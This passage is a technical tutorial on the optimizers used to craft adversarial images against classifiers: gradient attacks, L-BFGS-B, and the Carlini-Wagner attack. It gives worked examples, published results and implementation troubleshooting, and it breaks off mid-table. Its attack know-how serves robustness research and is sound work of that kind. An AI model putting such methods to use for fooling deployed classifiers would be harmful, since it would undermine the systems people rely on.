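# Second-order and quasi-Newton optimizers for crafting adversarial examples

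## The optimization problems behind an adversarial image

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that has been deliberately changed by a small amount so that a classifier mislabels it. The change can be too slight for a person to notice. Finding such a change is an optimization problem, and the programs that solve it are called attacks. Some attacks search for the most damaging change within a size limit, while others search for the smallest change that causes a mislabel. Researchers use attacks mainly to measure how reliable a classifier is and to generate training data for more robust ones.

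Almost all attacks in standard use follow the gradient, the list of first derivatives that gives the rate at which the classifier's loss changes with each pixel value. Another family of optimization methods, often much faster, also uses curvature, which is how the gradient itself changes as the pixel values change. Newton's method computes curvature from second derivatives, while quasi-Newton methods estimate it from successive gradients. The first adversarial attack on deep networks, in 2013, used a quasi-Newton method called box-constrained L-BFGS.

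### Images, scores and losses

An image with $n$ colour values is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so $n = 3{,}072$. A classifier turns $x$ into $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class. These are the logits, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability for the correct class $y$:

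$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The logit margin skips the probabilities and compares the correct class with its strongest rival:

$$M = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

The margin is the largest incorrect-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is negative while the classifier is right and positive once the classifier is wrong. For example, if the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The cross-entropy is then 0.17 and the margin is −2.

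An attacker can raise either the cross-entropy or the margin, but only the margin changes sign exactly where the predicted label changes. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of the others just under 0.10. The cross-entropy is 2.2, but the predicted label is still correct. If the correct class instead has a probability of 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51, the label is wrong even though the cross-entropy is only 0.71.

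### Two questions an attacker can ask

How small a change is enough to fool the classifier? That is the smallest-perturbation problem:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x') \ge z_y(x'), \quad 0 \le x'_i \le 1.$$

The maximum-loss problem fixes the size of the change in advance, at a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$, and concerns how much damage is possible within it:

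$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \quad 0 \le x'_i \le 1.$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the margin or a variant of one of them. The bars stand for a norm, usually L2 (Euclidean length) or L-infinity (the largest change to any single value). A change of 0.03 in one value and −0.04 in another has an L2 norm of 0.05 and an L-infinity norm of 0.04. On CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity limit is 8/255, or eight brightness levels of an 8-bit image. Both problems also have targeted versions, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

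A solution to the smallest-perturbation problem is more informative than a solution for one fixed limit $\varepsilon$. If the nearest misclassified image lies at distance $r$ from the original, the classifier is vulnerable at every limit $\varepsilon \geq r$. Benchmarks nonetheless mostly fix $\varepsilon$, attack every test image and report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

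The choice of solver depends partly on where the network enters each problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty of the smallest-perturbation problem to its constraint, which is highly nonlinear because it involves the whole network. In the maximum-loss problem, the usual constraints are simple, but the objective contains the network and is not concave, so a solver may stop at a local maximum far below the best one. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, and measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure.

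### Attacks that follow the gradient

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at $x$. For a small change $\delta$ the loss is roughly linear, $\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top \delta$, and the best $\delta$ within the limit then follows from algebra. Under an L-infinity limit every value can move by $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, so each should move the full distance in the direction that raises the loss. Under an L2 limit the values share one budget, and the best way to spend it is to move straight along the gradient:

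$$\delta_\infty = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

With $g = (0.3, -0.4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the L-infinity step is $(0.1, -0.1)$ and adds 0.07 to the linearized loss. The L2 step is $(0.06, -0.08)$ and adds 0.05.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the sign version as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the L2 version Fast Gradient L2. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that such a crude step works because networks behave almost linearly and images have very many dimensions. Under a linear approximation, an L-infinity step increases the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 is about 96 times their average.

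Their experiments support this, at least for the networks of the time. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ caused error rates of 99.9% in a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% in a deeper maxout network. For logistic regression the step is exactly optimal, since the loss depends on a linear score and rises steadily as that score falls. In that case, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling 3s from 7s. These figures are all for one fixed limit on the perturbation, though. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed for speed, and it does not try to find the smallest perturbation.

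On a deep network the linear approximation can fail well before the step reaches full length. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which in an attack is really ascent, takes many shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{(t)})\right) \quad \text{for L-infinity},$$

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\frac{g^{(t)}}{\|g^{(t)}\|_2}\right) \quad \text{for L2}.$$

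The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection back onto the allowed set. For L-infinity, this means clipping every value to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 1. For L2, a common recipe clips every value to between 0 and 1 and then, if the change is still longer than $\varepsilon$, shrinks it to that length. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe PGD as FGSM applied repeatedly and call it the canonical way to generate adversarial examples. Attackers often try several random starting points inside the allowed set.

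All of this depends on the gradient being informative, and sometimes it is not. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i,$$

so when the classifier is almost certain, with $p_y$ near 1, every coefficient is near 0. Multiply the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example by 100. The label is the same, but the second probability is now about $10^{-87}$, too small for ordinary single-precision arithmetic to hold, and the computed gradient is exactly zero. PGD then has nowhere to go, however close the nearest adversarial example may be. This is gradient masking: adversarial examples exist, but the gradients do not lead to them. Several defenses accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 depended on some form of it, and attackers got around them shortly after the acceptance decisions,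 as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, recount.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found one CIFAR-10 classifier in this state. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no label, was enough to make PGD work again. The classifier's robust accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy, but 41.16% under the same kind of attack on a rescaled margin. The choice of loss can thus matter more than any refinement of the optimizer.

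Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, now a standard test, combines four attacks. The first two are runs of APGD, a self-tuning version of PGD, one on cross-entropy and one on the rescaled margin. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation by linearizing the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

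### What curvature adds

A linear approximation gives a direction but no natural stopping place. The second-order Taylor expansion adds one more term:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

$H$ is the input Hessian, an $n$ by $n$ matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the derivative for pixel value $i$ changes as pixel value $j$ moves. The quadratic model is flat where $g + H\delta = 0$, so if $H$ has an inverse, the step to that point is

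$$\delta = -H^{-1} g.$$

This is the Newton step. It leads to a stationary point of the model, which can be a minimum, a maximum or neither.

A function of one variable shows the gain. Take $f(x) = e^x - 2x$, whose minimum is at $x = \ln 2 \approx 0.6931$. Its slope is $e^x - 2$ and its second derivative is $e^x$. At $x = 0$, the slope is −1 and the second derivative is 1, so Newton's method moves to $x = 1$. There the slope is about 0.718 and the second derivative is about 2.718, so it moves back by 0.718/2.718, or about 0.264, to 0.736.

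A quasi-Newton method estimates the curvature from changes in the slope instead of computing the second derivative. With an initial curvature guess of 1, it also moves from 0 to 1. The slope rises from −1 at 0 to 0.718 at 1, which suggests a curvature of 1.718, so the next step is 0.718/1.718, or 0.418, back to 0.582. Plain gradient descent multiplies the slope by a fixed number, here 0.25, to get each step.

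| Step | Gradient descent | Quasi-Newton | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | 0.4290 | 0.5820 | 0.7358 |
| 3 | 0.5451 | 0.6767 | 0.6940 |
| 4 | 0.6139 | 0.6941 | 0.6931 |

After four steps, gradient descent is off by 0.08, the quasi-Newton method by 0.0009 and Newton's method by 0.0000004. The comparison is a little unfair, since gradient descent would have beaten both if it had multiplied the gradient by 0.5. But 0.5 is one over the curvature at the minimum, and a gradient method can find that value only by luck or tuning.

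With many variables, tuning the step size is no longer enough. Suppose a quadratic function has curvature 100 along one axis and 1 along another. Gradient descent diverges along the steep axis if the step size is above 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, the error along the shallow axis shrinks by 1% per step, so halving it takes 69 steps, whereas Newton's method reaches the minimum in one.

Quasi-Newton methods carry over to many variables by keeping a matrix $B$ in place of $H$ and requiring it to reproduce the latest change in the gradient:

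$$B\,(x^{(t+1)} - x^{(t)}) = g^{(t+1)} - g^{(t)}.$$

Each new gradient shows the curvature only along the direction of the last step, so the estimate takes time to become accurate. L-BFGS saves memory by storing a few recent steps and gradient changes instead of the matrix.

### The case for stopping at gradients

If curvature helps this much on a simple bowl, gradient attacks might be missing adversarial examples far worse than the ones they find. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT had a practical reason to care about this in 2017. They were developing adversarial training, which fits a classifier to adversarial examples made during training, by solving

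$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} \; \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $\delta$ ranges over the allowed changes. The inner problem is the maximum-loss problem. A classifier trained on poor solutions to it has learned to resist only poor attacks.

Their evidence came from running PGD from many random starting points around the same image until the loss levelled off. The runs ended at many distinct local maxima with similar loss values. The 2018 lecture notes show this for five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with no outliers among the final values. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, the slides of a talk on the work, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the maxima PGD finds are close to the global ones. This is the basis for the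 idea of PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary. If following gradients ends at about the same loss from any starting point, a network that withstands PGD should withstand other attacks that use only gradients. The idea is a conjecture from experiments, and the slides put a question mark after the phrase.

They also state as a "key caveat" that they had checked the reliability of their attacks only from a first-order perspective, and that much better local maxima could exist that first-order methods cannot easily reach. This caveat is serious because every value in those experiments came from a PGD run, so a high, narrow peak that no gradient path leads to would not appear in the results.

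Later work found that first-order attacks could still be improved. Croce and Hein lowered the reported robust accuracy of the group's CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 from 47.04% to 44.04%. APGD alone, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, lowered it to 44.75%, so most of the reduction required neither a new loss nor second derivatives. Running the attacks longer may help further. When Liang and colleagues ran APGD and FAB past AutoAttack's default number of iterations, the best values often appeared only after that default, although a higher loss does not necessarily mean that another image is misclassified.

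So there was room for a better optimizer, as Mądry's group had said. Newton-type methods converge faster than gradient methods on many smooth problems, and a quasi-Newton method had produced the first adversarial examples for deep networks. Yet in 2023 Liang and colleagues wrote that the algorithms in common use "predominantly rely on projected gradient", and none of AutoAttack's four components takes a Newton or quasi-Newton step.

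## Running the original attack: box-constrained L-BFGS

The first published attack on deep networks took quasi-Newton steps. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) chose an image $x$ and a wrong label $t$, then looked for the image nearest to $x$ that the network assigns to $t$. This is the targeted version of the smallest-perturbation problem.

Their optimizer, L-BFGS-B, can keep every pixel value between two bounds, but it cannot enforce a condition on the predicted label. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced that condition with a penalty. With $r$ for the change to the image, the problem becomes:

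$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\| + \ell(x+r, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The loss here measures how far the network is from predicting $t$, so the attack lowers it instead of raising it. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, it is $-\log p_t$. The positive number $c$ sets the price of distance relative to loss. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the attack solves the problem repeatedly:

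1. Choose a target label $t$.
2. Choose a value of $c$ and run L-BFGS-B, starting from the original image.
3. Check whether the network now predicts $t$.
4. Adjust $c$ and return to step 2, keeping the shortest change that has worked so far.

Later descriptions, such as the one in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, mostly square the distance, so the penalty's gradient is $2cr$. Squaring also makes the penalty differentiable at $r = 0$, where the attack starts and the plain length has no derivative.

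### Which value of c gives the smallest change

With the objective above, the smallest change to the image comes from the largest $c$ that still produces the target label. Very small values of $c$ succeed easily but give large changes, because they penalize distance so lightly that the optimizer can move far from the original image. Szegedy and colleagues describe searching for the minimum $c > 0$ that produces the target label, which is the wrong end of the range for this objective.

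A short argument confirms this. Let $r_1$ be the best change at price $c_1$ and $r_2$ the best change at a higher price $c_2$, with losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own price:

$$c_1\|r_1\| + \ell_1 \le c_1\|r_2\| + \ell_2, \qquad c_2\|r_2\| + \ell_2 \le c_2\|r_1\| + \ell_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(c_2 - c_1)(\|r_2\| - \|r_1\|) \le 0$, so $r_2$ cannot be longer than $r_1$.

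For a concrete case, take one pixel value and two classes, and suppose the target's logit exceeds the other by $10r - 2$. The label changes at $r = 0.2$, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{2 - 10r})$. Minimizing $cr$ plus this loss gives:

| $c$ | Best $r$ | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | target |
| 3 | 0.285 | target |
| 4.9 | 0.204 | target |
| 7 | 0.115 | original |
| 9 | 0 | original |

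The successful changes shrink towards 0.2 as $c$ rises towards 5, and above 5 the attack fails. The changes that Szegedy and colleagues reported are small, so the slip is probably in the sentence and not in their code. Wiyatno and colleagues repeat the slip. They also multiply the distance by $c$ and describe raising it until an adversarial example appears, but raising it makes the attack more likely to fail. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) effectively applies the constant to the loss instead, so a value of zero always fails and the lowest value that succeeds is the right one. Anyone reading or writing code for this attack should check which term the constant multiplies before trusting the direction of the search.

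### Why the answer is usually approximate

Szegedy and colleagues note that their penalty method would be exact for a convex loss, but that neural networks are not convex in general. Convexity affects the curve of the lowest achievable loss against the length of the change. For a convex loss, this curve is also convex, and every point on it is optimal for some penalty weight $c$. A non-convex loss can make the curve bulge upward, and no value of $c$ selects a point on the bulge.

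Suppose a two-class network allows changes of length 0, 1 or 2, and the lowest losses at those lengths are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.01 respectively. The label changes once the loss falls below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so a change of length 1 is enough. But the total, $c$ times the length plus the loss, is lower at length 1 than at length 0 only if $c$ is below 0.4, and lower than at length 2 only if $c$ is above 0.59. No value of $c$ meets both conditions, so the search returns a change of length 2, twice as long as necessary. On a real network, the optimizer may also stop at a poor local minimum.

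Even a convex loss guarantees the exact answer only when there are two classes. With $K$ classes, the target can be the most likely class at any probability above $1/K$, so there is no single loss level at which the label changes. Lowering the scores of classes that were never close to being the most likely also reduces cross-entropy, so part of the perturbation goes toward that.

For a linear classifier, the images that receive one particular wrong label form a convex region, but the images that receive any wrong label generally do not. Tabacof and Valle point out that the untargeted problem is therefore non-convex even for a linear model. An attacker who wants the nearest wrong label would have to run the attack once per label. Tabacof and Valle thought this would take too much computation on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes in its standard version, so they drew target labels at random.

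### How L-BFGS-B chooses a step

Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, designed L-BFGS-B for problems with many variables, simple bounds and no available second derivatives. Write $s$ and $y$ for the steps and gradient changes that it stores:

$$s = x^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}, \qquad y = g^{(k+1)} - g^{(k)}.$$

Byrd and colleagues stored the latest 4 pairs in their tests, and Tabacof and Valle stored 15 for their attack.

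When no variable is near a bound, ordinary L-BFGS turns these pairs into a direction with a procedure called the two-loop recursion. It multiplies the gradient by an approximate inverse Hessian without ever building the matrix. Start with $q = g$ and go through the pairs from newest to oldest:

$$a_i = \frac{s_i^\top q}{s_i^\top y_i}, \qquad q \leftarrow q - a_i y_i.$$

Next, scale the result by a rough guess at the inverse curvature, taken from the newest pair:

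$$v = \gamma q, \qquad \gamma = \frac{s^\top y}{y^\top y}.$$

Then go back through the pairs from oldest to newest:

$$b_i = \frac{y_i^\top v}{s_i^\top y_i}, \qquad v \leftarrow v + (a_i - b_i)\, s_i.$$

The search direction is $-v$.

Here is the whole calculation for two variables and one stored pair, $s = (0.1, 0)$ and $y = (0.4, 0.1)$, with gradient $g = (1, 1)$:

- The product $s^\top y$ is 0.04, so $a = 0.1/0.04 = 2.5$.
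- Subtracting $2.5\,y$ from the gradient leaves $q = (0, 0.75)$.
- The scale is $\gamma = 0.04/0.17 = 0.235$, which gives $v = (0, 0.176)$.
- In the second loop, $b = 0.0176/0.04 = 0.441$, so the first entry of $v$ grows by $(2.5 - 0.441) \times 0.1 = 0.206$.

The direction is about $-(0.206, 0.176)$. If the true Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is consistent with the stored pair because $Hs = y$, the Newton step is about $-(0.143, 0.429)$. The two differ mainly in the second variable. The stored step moved only the first variable, so L-BFGS knows how the gradient responds to that one and has to guess for the other. Its guess amounts to a curvature of 4.25 along the second axis, where the true value is 2, and the step there is much too short.

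One pair doesn't help much. On this quadratic, the Newton step lowers the objective by 0.286 and the L-BFGS step by 0.230. A plain gradient step scaled by the same $\gamma$ lowers it by 0.249, slightly more than the L-BFGS step does. L-BFGS becomes useful once its steps have covered several directions, and an image has hundreds or thousands of directions.

### Keeping pixels within their bounds

Pixel limits complicate the calculation. Clipping a quasi-Newton step to the allowed range is not safe, because the best move for one pixel depends on where the others end up. L-BFGS-B instead decides which pixels to hold at their bounds before it computes the main step. For this it needs the approximate Hessian $B$ as well as its inverse, so Byrd and colleagues replaced the two-loop recursion with a compact formula:

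$$B = \theta I - W M W^\top.$$

Here $\theta$ is a single scaling number, $W$ is a tall, narrow matrix built from the stored pairs, and $M$ is a very small square matrix. Each iteration then has four stages:

1. **Follow a bent path.** The algorithm moves against the gradient and stops each variable when it reaches a bound, while the rest continue. It looks for the first local minimum of the quadratic model along this path, and holds fixed every variable that is at a bound there.
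2. **Improve the free variables.** It minimizes the quadratic model over the remaining variables, ignoring their bounds, and then shortens the move until every value is back in range.
3. **Search along the line.** It tries the full step $p$ from the current point and shrinks it by a factor $\lambda$ until the true objective $F$ has fallen enough: $F(x + \lambda p) \le F(x) + 10^{-4}\lambda\, g^\top p$.
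4. **Update the memory.** It computes the new gradient and stores the new pair, but only if $s^\top y$ is sufficiently positive.

On MNIST, the first stage matters from the start because most background pixels are exactly 0, and any that would need to darken cannot move. By contrast, two pixels at 0.9 and 0.5 with equal derivatives would brighten together until the first reached 1, and then only the second would continue.

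The test in the fourth stage discards the pair $(s, y)$ if the loss curves downwards along the step, because $s^\top y$ is then negative. This keeps $B$ positive definite, so every search direction leads downhill, but it also means that L-BFGS-B can never represent negative curvature. The squared penalty reduces this problem somewhat by adding $2c\|s\|^2$ to $s^\top y$, so large values of $c$ make the objective closer to convex.

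Byrd and colleagues designed box-constrained L-BFGS for large problems whose Hessians are dense and inconvenient to compute, and image attacks fit that description. They thought the method was less likely to be competitive when an exact Hessian is available. When they gave a rival solver exact second derivatives, its iteration count and running time fell considerably on most problems. Their test problems had between 44 and 2,000 variables. An MNIST image has 784, but the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle attacked takes 146,523 input values, about 73 times as many as the largest test problem.

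### What the attack found in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues ran the attack on small MNIST networks, on AlexNet (the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition) and on a very large network trained on YouTube images. They report that they always managed to produce a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. To measure the changes, they used a root-mean-square average called distortion:

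$$\text{distortion} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}{n}} = \frac{\|x' - x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The L2 norm equals the distortion multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, which is 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels. The table gives the average distortion needed to reduce each network's accuracy on its training images to 0%, and the corresponding L2 norm.

| MNIST classifier | Ordinary test error | Average distortion | L2 norm |
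|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features plus softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, made the linear classifiers harder to fool but worse at recognizing digits. The deeper networks were far more accurate than the linear ones, but about as easy to fool as the linear classifier with the least weight decay.

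For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, about a tenth of the typical MNIST figure. The displayed examples, which Szegedy and colleagues say they picked strictly at random, were all labelled "ostrich". If $n$ counts the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, the average distortion corresponds to an L2 norm of about 2.5. That is larger than for most of the MNIST networks, but the change is spread over 192 times as many values. AlexNet therefore looks more fragile than most of the MNIST networks when measured by distortion, but less fragile when measured by L2 norm.

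Szegedy and colleagues also tested the examples made for one MNIST network on the other networks. This table shows some of the resulting error rates, with random noise for comparison.

| Examples made for | Distortion | Linear, decay 0.0001 | 100-unit layers | 200-unit layers | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, decay 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, decay 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
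| 100-unit layers | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit layers | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Noise stronger than most of the attacks hardly affected the deeper networks, so the direction of a change matters more than its size. Transfer between networks was uneven, and the examples that transferred best also had perturbations more than twice as large as most of the others, so it is hard to attribute their transfer to the source network alone. Some of the other published rates are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. For example, the linear classifier with weight decay 1 misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but also 21.2% of the unmodified training images.

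By continually mixing fresh adversarial examples into the training data, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the test error of a 100-unit network to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone. The improvement appeared only when they also attacked the outputs of the hidden layers.

These experiments show that adversarial examples exist close to ordinary images. None of them compares L-BFGS-B with plain gradient descent on the same objective, so they don't show whether finding the examples required curvature information. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained their MNIST networks with L-BFGS, so they had it at hand.

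*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), a thesis, repeated the attack and found somewhat larger distortions. On a network with two 200-unit layers, the mean distortion for 900 MNIST examples was 0.089, against 0.065 in the original. On VGG16, a later ImageNet network, the mean was 0.0107 over 112 examples. The networks and implementations differ, so the gap does not show which search was better. The thesis also reports that FGSM and its iterated form were faster than L-BFGS but generally produced larger distortions.

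### Building the attack and setting its options

Tabacof and Valle published a complete procedure for the attack. They put the constant $C$ on the loss, start it at a very small value and double it until the attack succeeds. They then bisect between zero and that value to find where the attack starts to succeed. Each run of L-BFGS-B starts from the previous solution and stops after at most 150 iterations. If the first success comes after ten doublings, the bisection needs about ten more runs, and the whole search can take 3,000 iterations for one image.

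Starting from the previous solution saves time, but it can keep the solver in the same poor local minimum. Bisection also assumes that success changes to failure only once along the range of $C$, which isn't guaranteed when the solver finds only local minima. It is worth keeping the shortest successful change from the entire search, even if it didn't come from the last run, and repeating the search from a few slightly perturbed starting images.

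Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, included an implementation that used L-BFGS-B with a squared L2 penalty and searched over the penalty's weight (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017). If the user named no target, it used the label reached by a simple gradient attack. This is a sensible default because a gradient attack tends to reach a nearby class, whereas a random target may be much farther away. For the same reason, comparing L-BFGS results for random targets with those of an untargeted attack is not very informative. A second version, for small inputs only, estimated gradients numerically. With one-sided differences, a single gradient of an MNIST image would take 785 evaluations of the network. The library also included SLSQP, a solver that accepts the label constraint directly and needs no search over $c$.

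Attack libraries change between releases. Rauber and colleagues warn that even a minor new version of Foolbox can alter benchmark results, and they ask users to report the version number. If a current library has no L-BFGS attack, rebuilding one takes little code, because SciPy provides L-BFGS-B and any deep-learning framework can supply the loss and its gradient. PyTorch's own L-BFGS optimizer accepts no bounds, so an attack that uses it must keep the pixels in range another way.

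Zhu, Byrd and colleagues list an upgrade of the solver from version 2.1 to 3.0 in August 2011. According to the header of the *lbfgsb.f Source File* (2011), version 3.0 performs significantly better because of a change to the minimization over free variables, and it corrects an error in how the program estimated machine precision.

### Loss, precision and signs of failure

The targeted cross-entropy avoids one form of gradient masking. In the earlier example with logits of 400, 200 and 100, the untargeted gradient was exactly zero in single precision. If the attacker instead targets the second class, the gradient is close to $\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2$, which does not shrink as the classifier becomes more certain. The program must compute the loss directly from the logits, because the probability of the second class rounds to zero.

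The gradient vanishes once the network is confident in the target class. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, prove this and point out that taking the gradient's sign does not help once rounding has set the gradient to zero. This is mostly harmless for a smallest-perturbation attack, since the best solution is near the boundary between classes. It can slow a search that begins with too little weight on distance, because the solver then moves far into the target class, where only the distance penalty pulls it back.

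Ozbulak and colleagues also compared losses on ImageNet, using plain gradient steps of equal size and 1,000 examples for each loss. Targeted cross-entropy took 55 steps on average to produce the target label, compared with 80 for the target's logit alone, 95 for a logit margin and 116 for the sign of the cross-entropy gradient. Cross-entropy also needed the smallest total L2 change. This experiment used no curvature information, so the L-BFGS attack's reputation for small changes may come partly from its loss.

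Rounding causes more trouble for a quasi-Newton method than for gradient descent, because $y$ is the difference between two similar gradients. If a gradient entry of 0.5 changes by a millionth, single-precision rounding can distort that change by up to 6%, before counting any errors inside the network. SciPy's default stopping rule may also be too strict for single precision. It stops the solver when the relative improvement falls below about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but single precision resolves a loss to only about one part in ten million. Near the end of a run, the line search may therefore be comparing rounding errors, and running the network in double precision is a simple way to check.

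Saving the adversarial image in 8-bit format can also restore the original label, because the search stops just past the class boundary and rounding can push the image back across it. An average distortion of 0.0065 is about 1.7 brightness levels, and rounding to whole levels adds an error of roughly 0.3 levels.

| What happens | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The change stays at zero for every $c$ | Zero gradient, or every $c$ is too high | Inspect the gradient; run with $c = 0$ |
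| The solver stops after one or two steps | Rounding noise in the line search | Use double precision |
| The target label never appears, even at $c = 0$ | Masked gradient or poor local minimum | Use a logit margin; change the starting point |
| Success comes and goes as $c$ rises | Different local minima | Keep the shortest success; use several starts |
| The saved image has its old label | Rounding to 8 bits | Retest the saved file; move slightly past the boundary |

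The run with $c = 0$ removes the penalty on distance, so the solver can change the image by any amount the box constraint allows. If this run fails, adjusting $c$ will not help. Since any single search can fail, Rauber and colleagues advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds.

In *Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) used the Foolbox attack on networks that detect whether someone has resized, filtered or enhanced a photograph. Their results allow a rough comparison with gradient methods. L-BFGS (with default settings), iterated FGSM and PGD all succeeded on 98% to 100% of the images, although PGD needed different settings for the enhancement task.

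The attacks differed more when Barni and colleagues fed the same images to a detector with retrained final layers. For one of the two network designs, the retrained detector's accuracy on the attacked images was:

| Detection task | L-BFGS | Iterated FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 20.3% | 0.6% | 31.5% |
| Median filtering | 39.7% | 4.3% | 81.9% |
| Contrast enhancement | 35.1% | 93.9% | 91.8% |

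Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so iterated FGSM transferred best on two tasks and L-BFGS on the third. The perturbations differed in size, so these results don't give a clean ranking. But against the networks they were built to fool, the two gradient attacks worked as reliably as L-BFGS.

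## Choosing a solver for the smallest perturbation after L-BFGS

Attacks that followed the 2013 one usually changed the loss, the treatment of the pixel bounds and the optimizer all at once, so a smaller perturbation doesn't by itself show that the new optimizer was better. The best evidence for separating these effects comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested many combinations and built their own attack from those that worked best.

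### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also trade distance against a loss, but they put the constant on the loss:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

They compared seven choices of $f$ and adopted one based on the logits, where $t$ is the target label:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; 0\right).$$

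This loss falls as the target class's logit approaches the largest other logit, and it is zero once the target's logit is the largest. Only the distance term then remains, so the optimizer moves back towards the original image.

The flat part makes the choice of $c$ much less delicate. Take the earlier one-pixel example, in which the target's logit exceeds the other by $10r - 2$ and the label changes at $r = 0.2$. Minimizing $r^2$ plus $c$ times the loss gives:

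| $c$ | Best $r$, logit margin | Best $r$, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.150 (fails) | 0.107 (fails) |
| 0.06 | 0.200 | 0.171 (fails) |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.374 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.435 |

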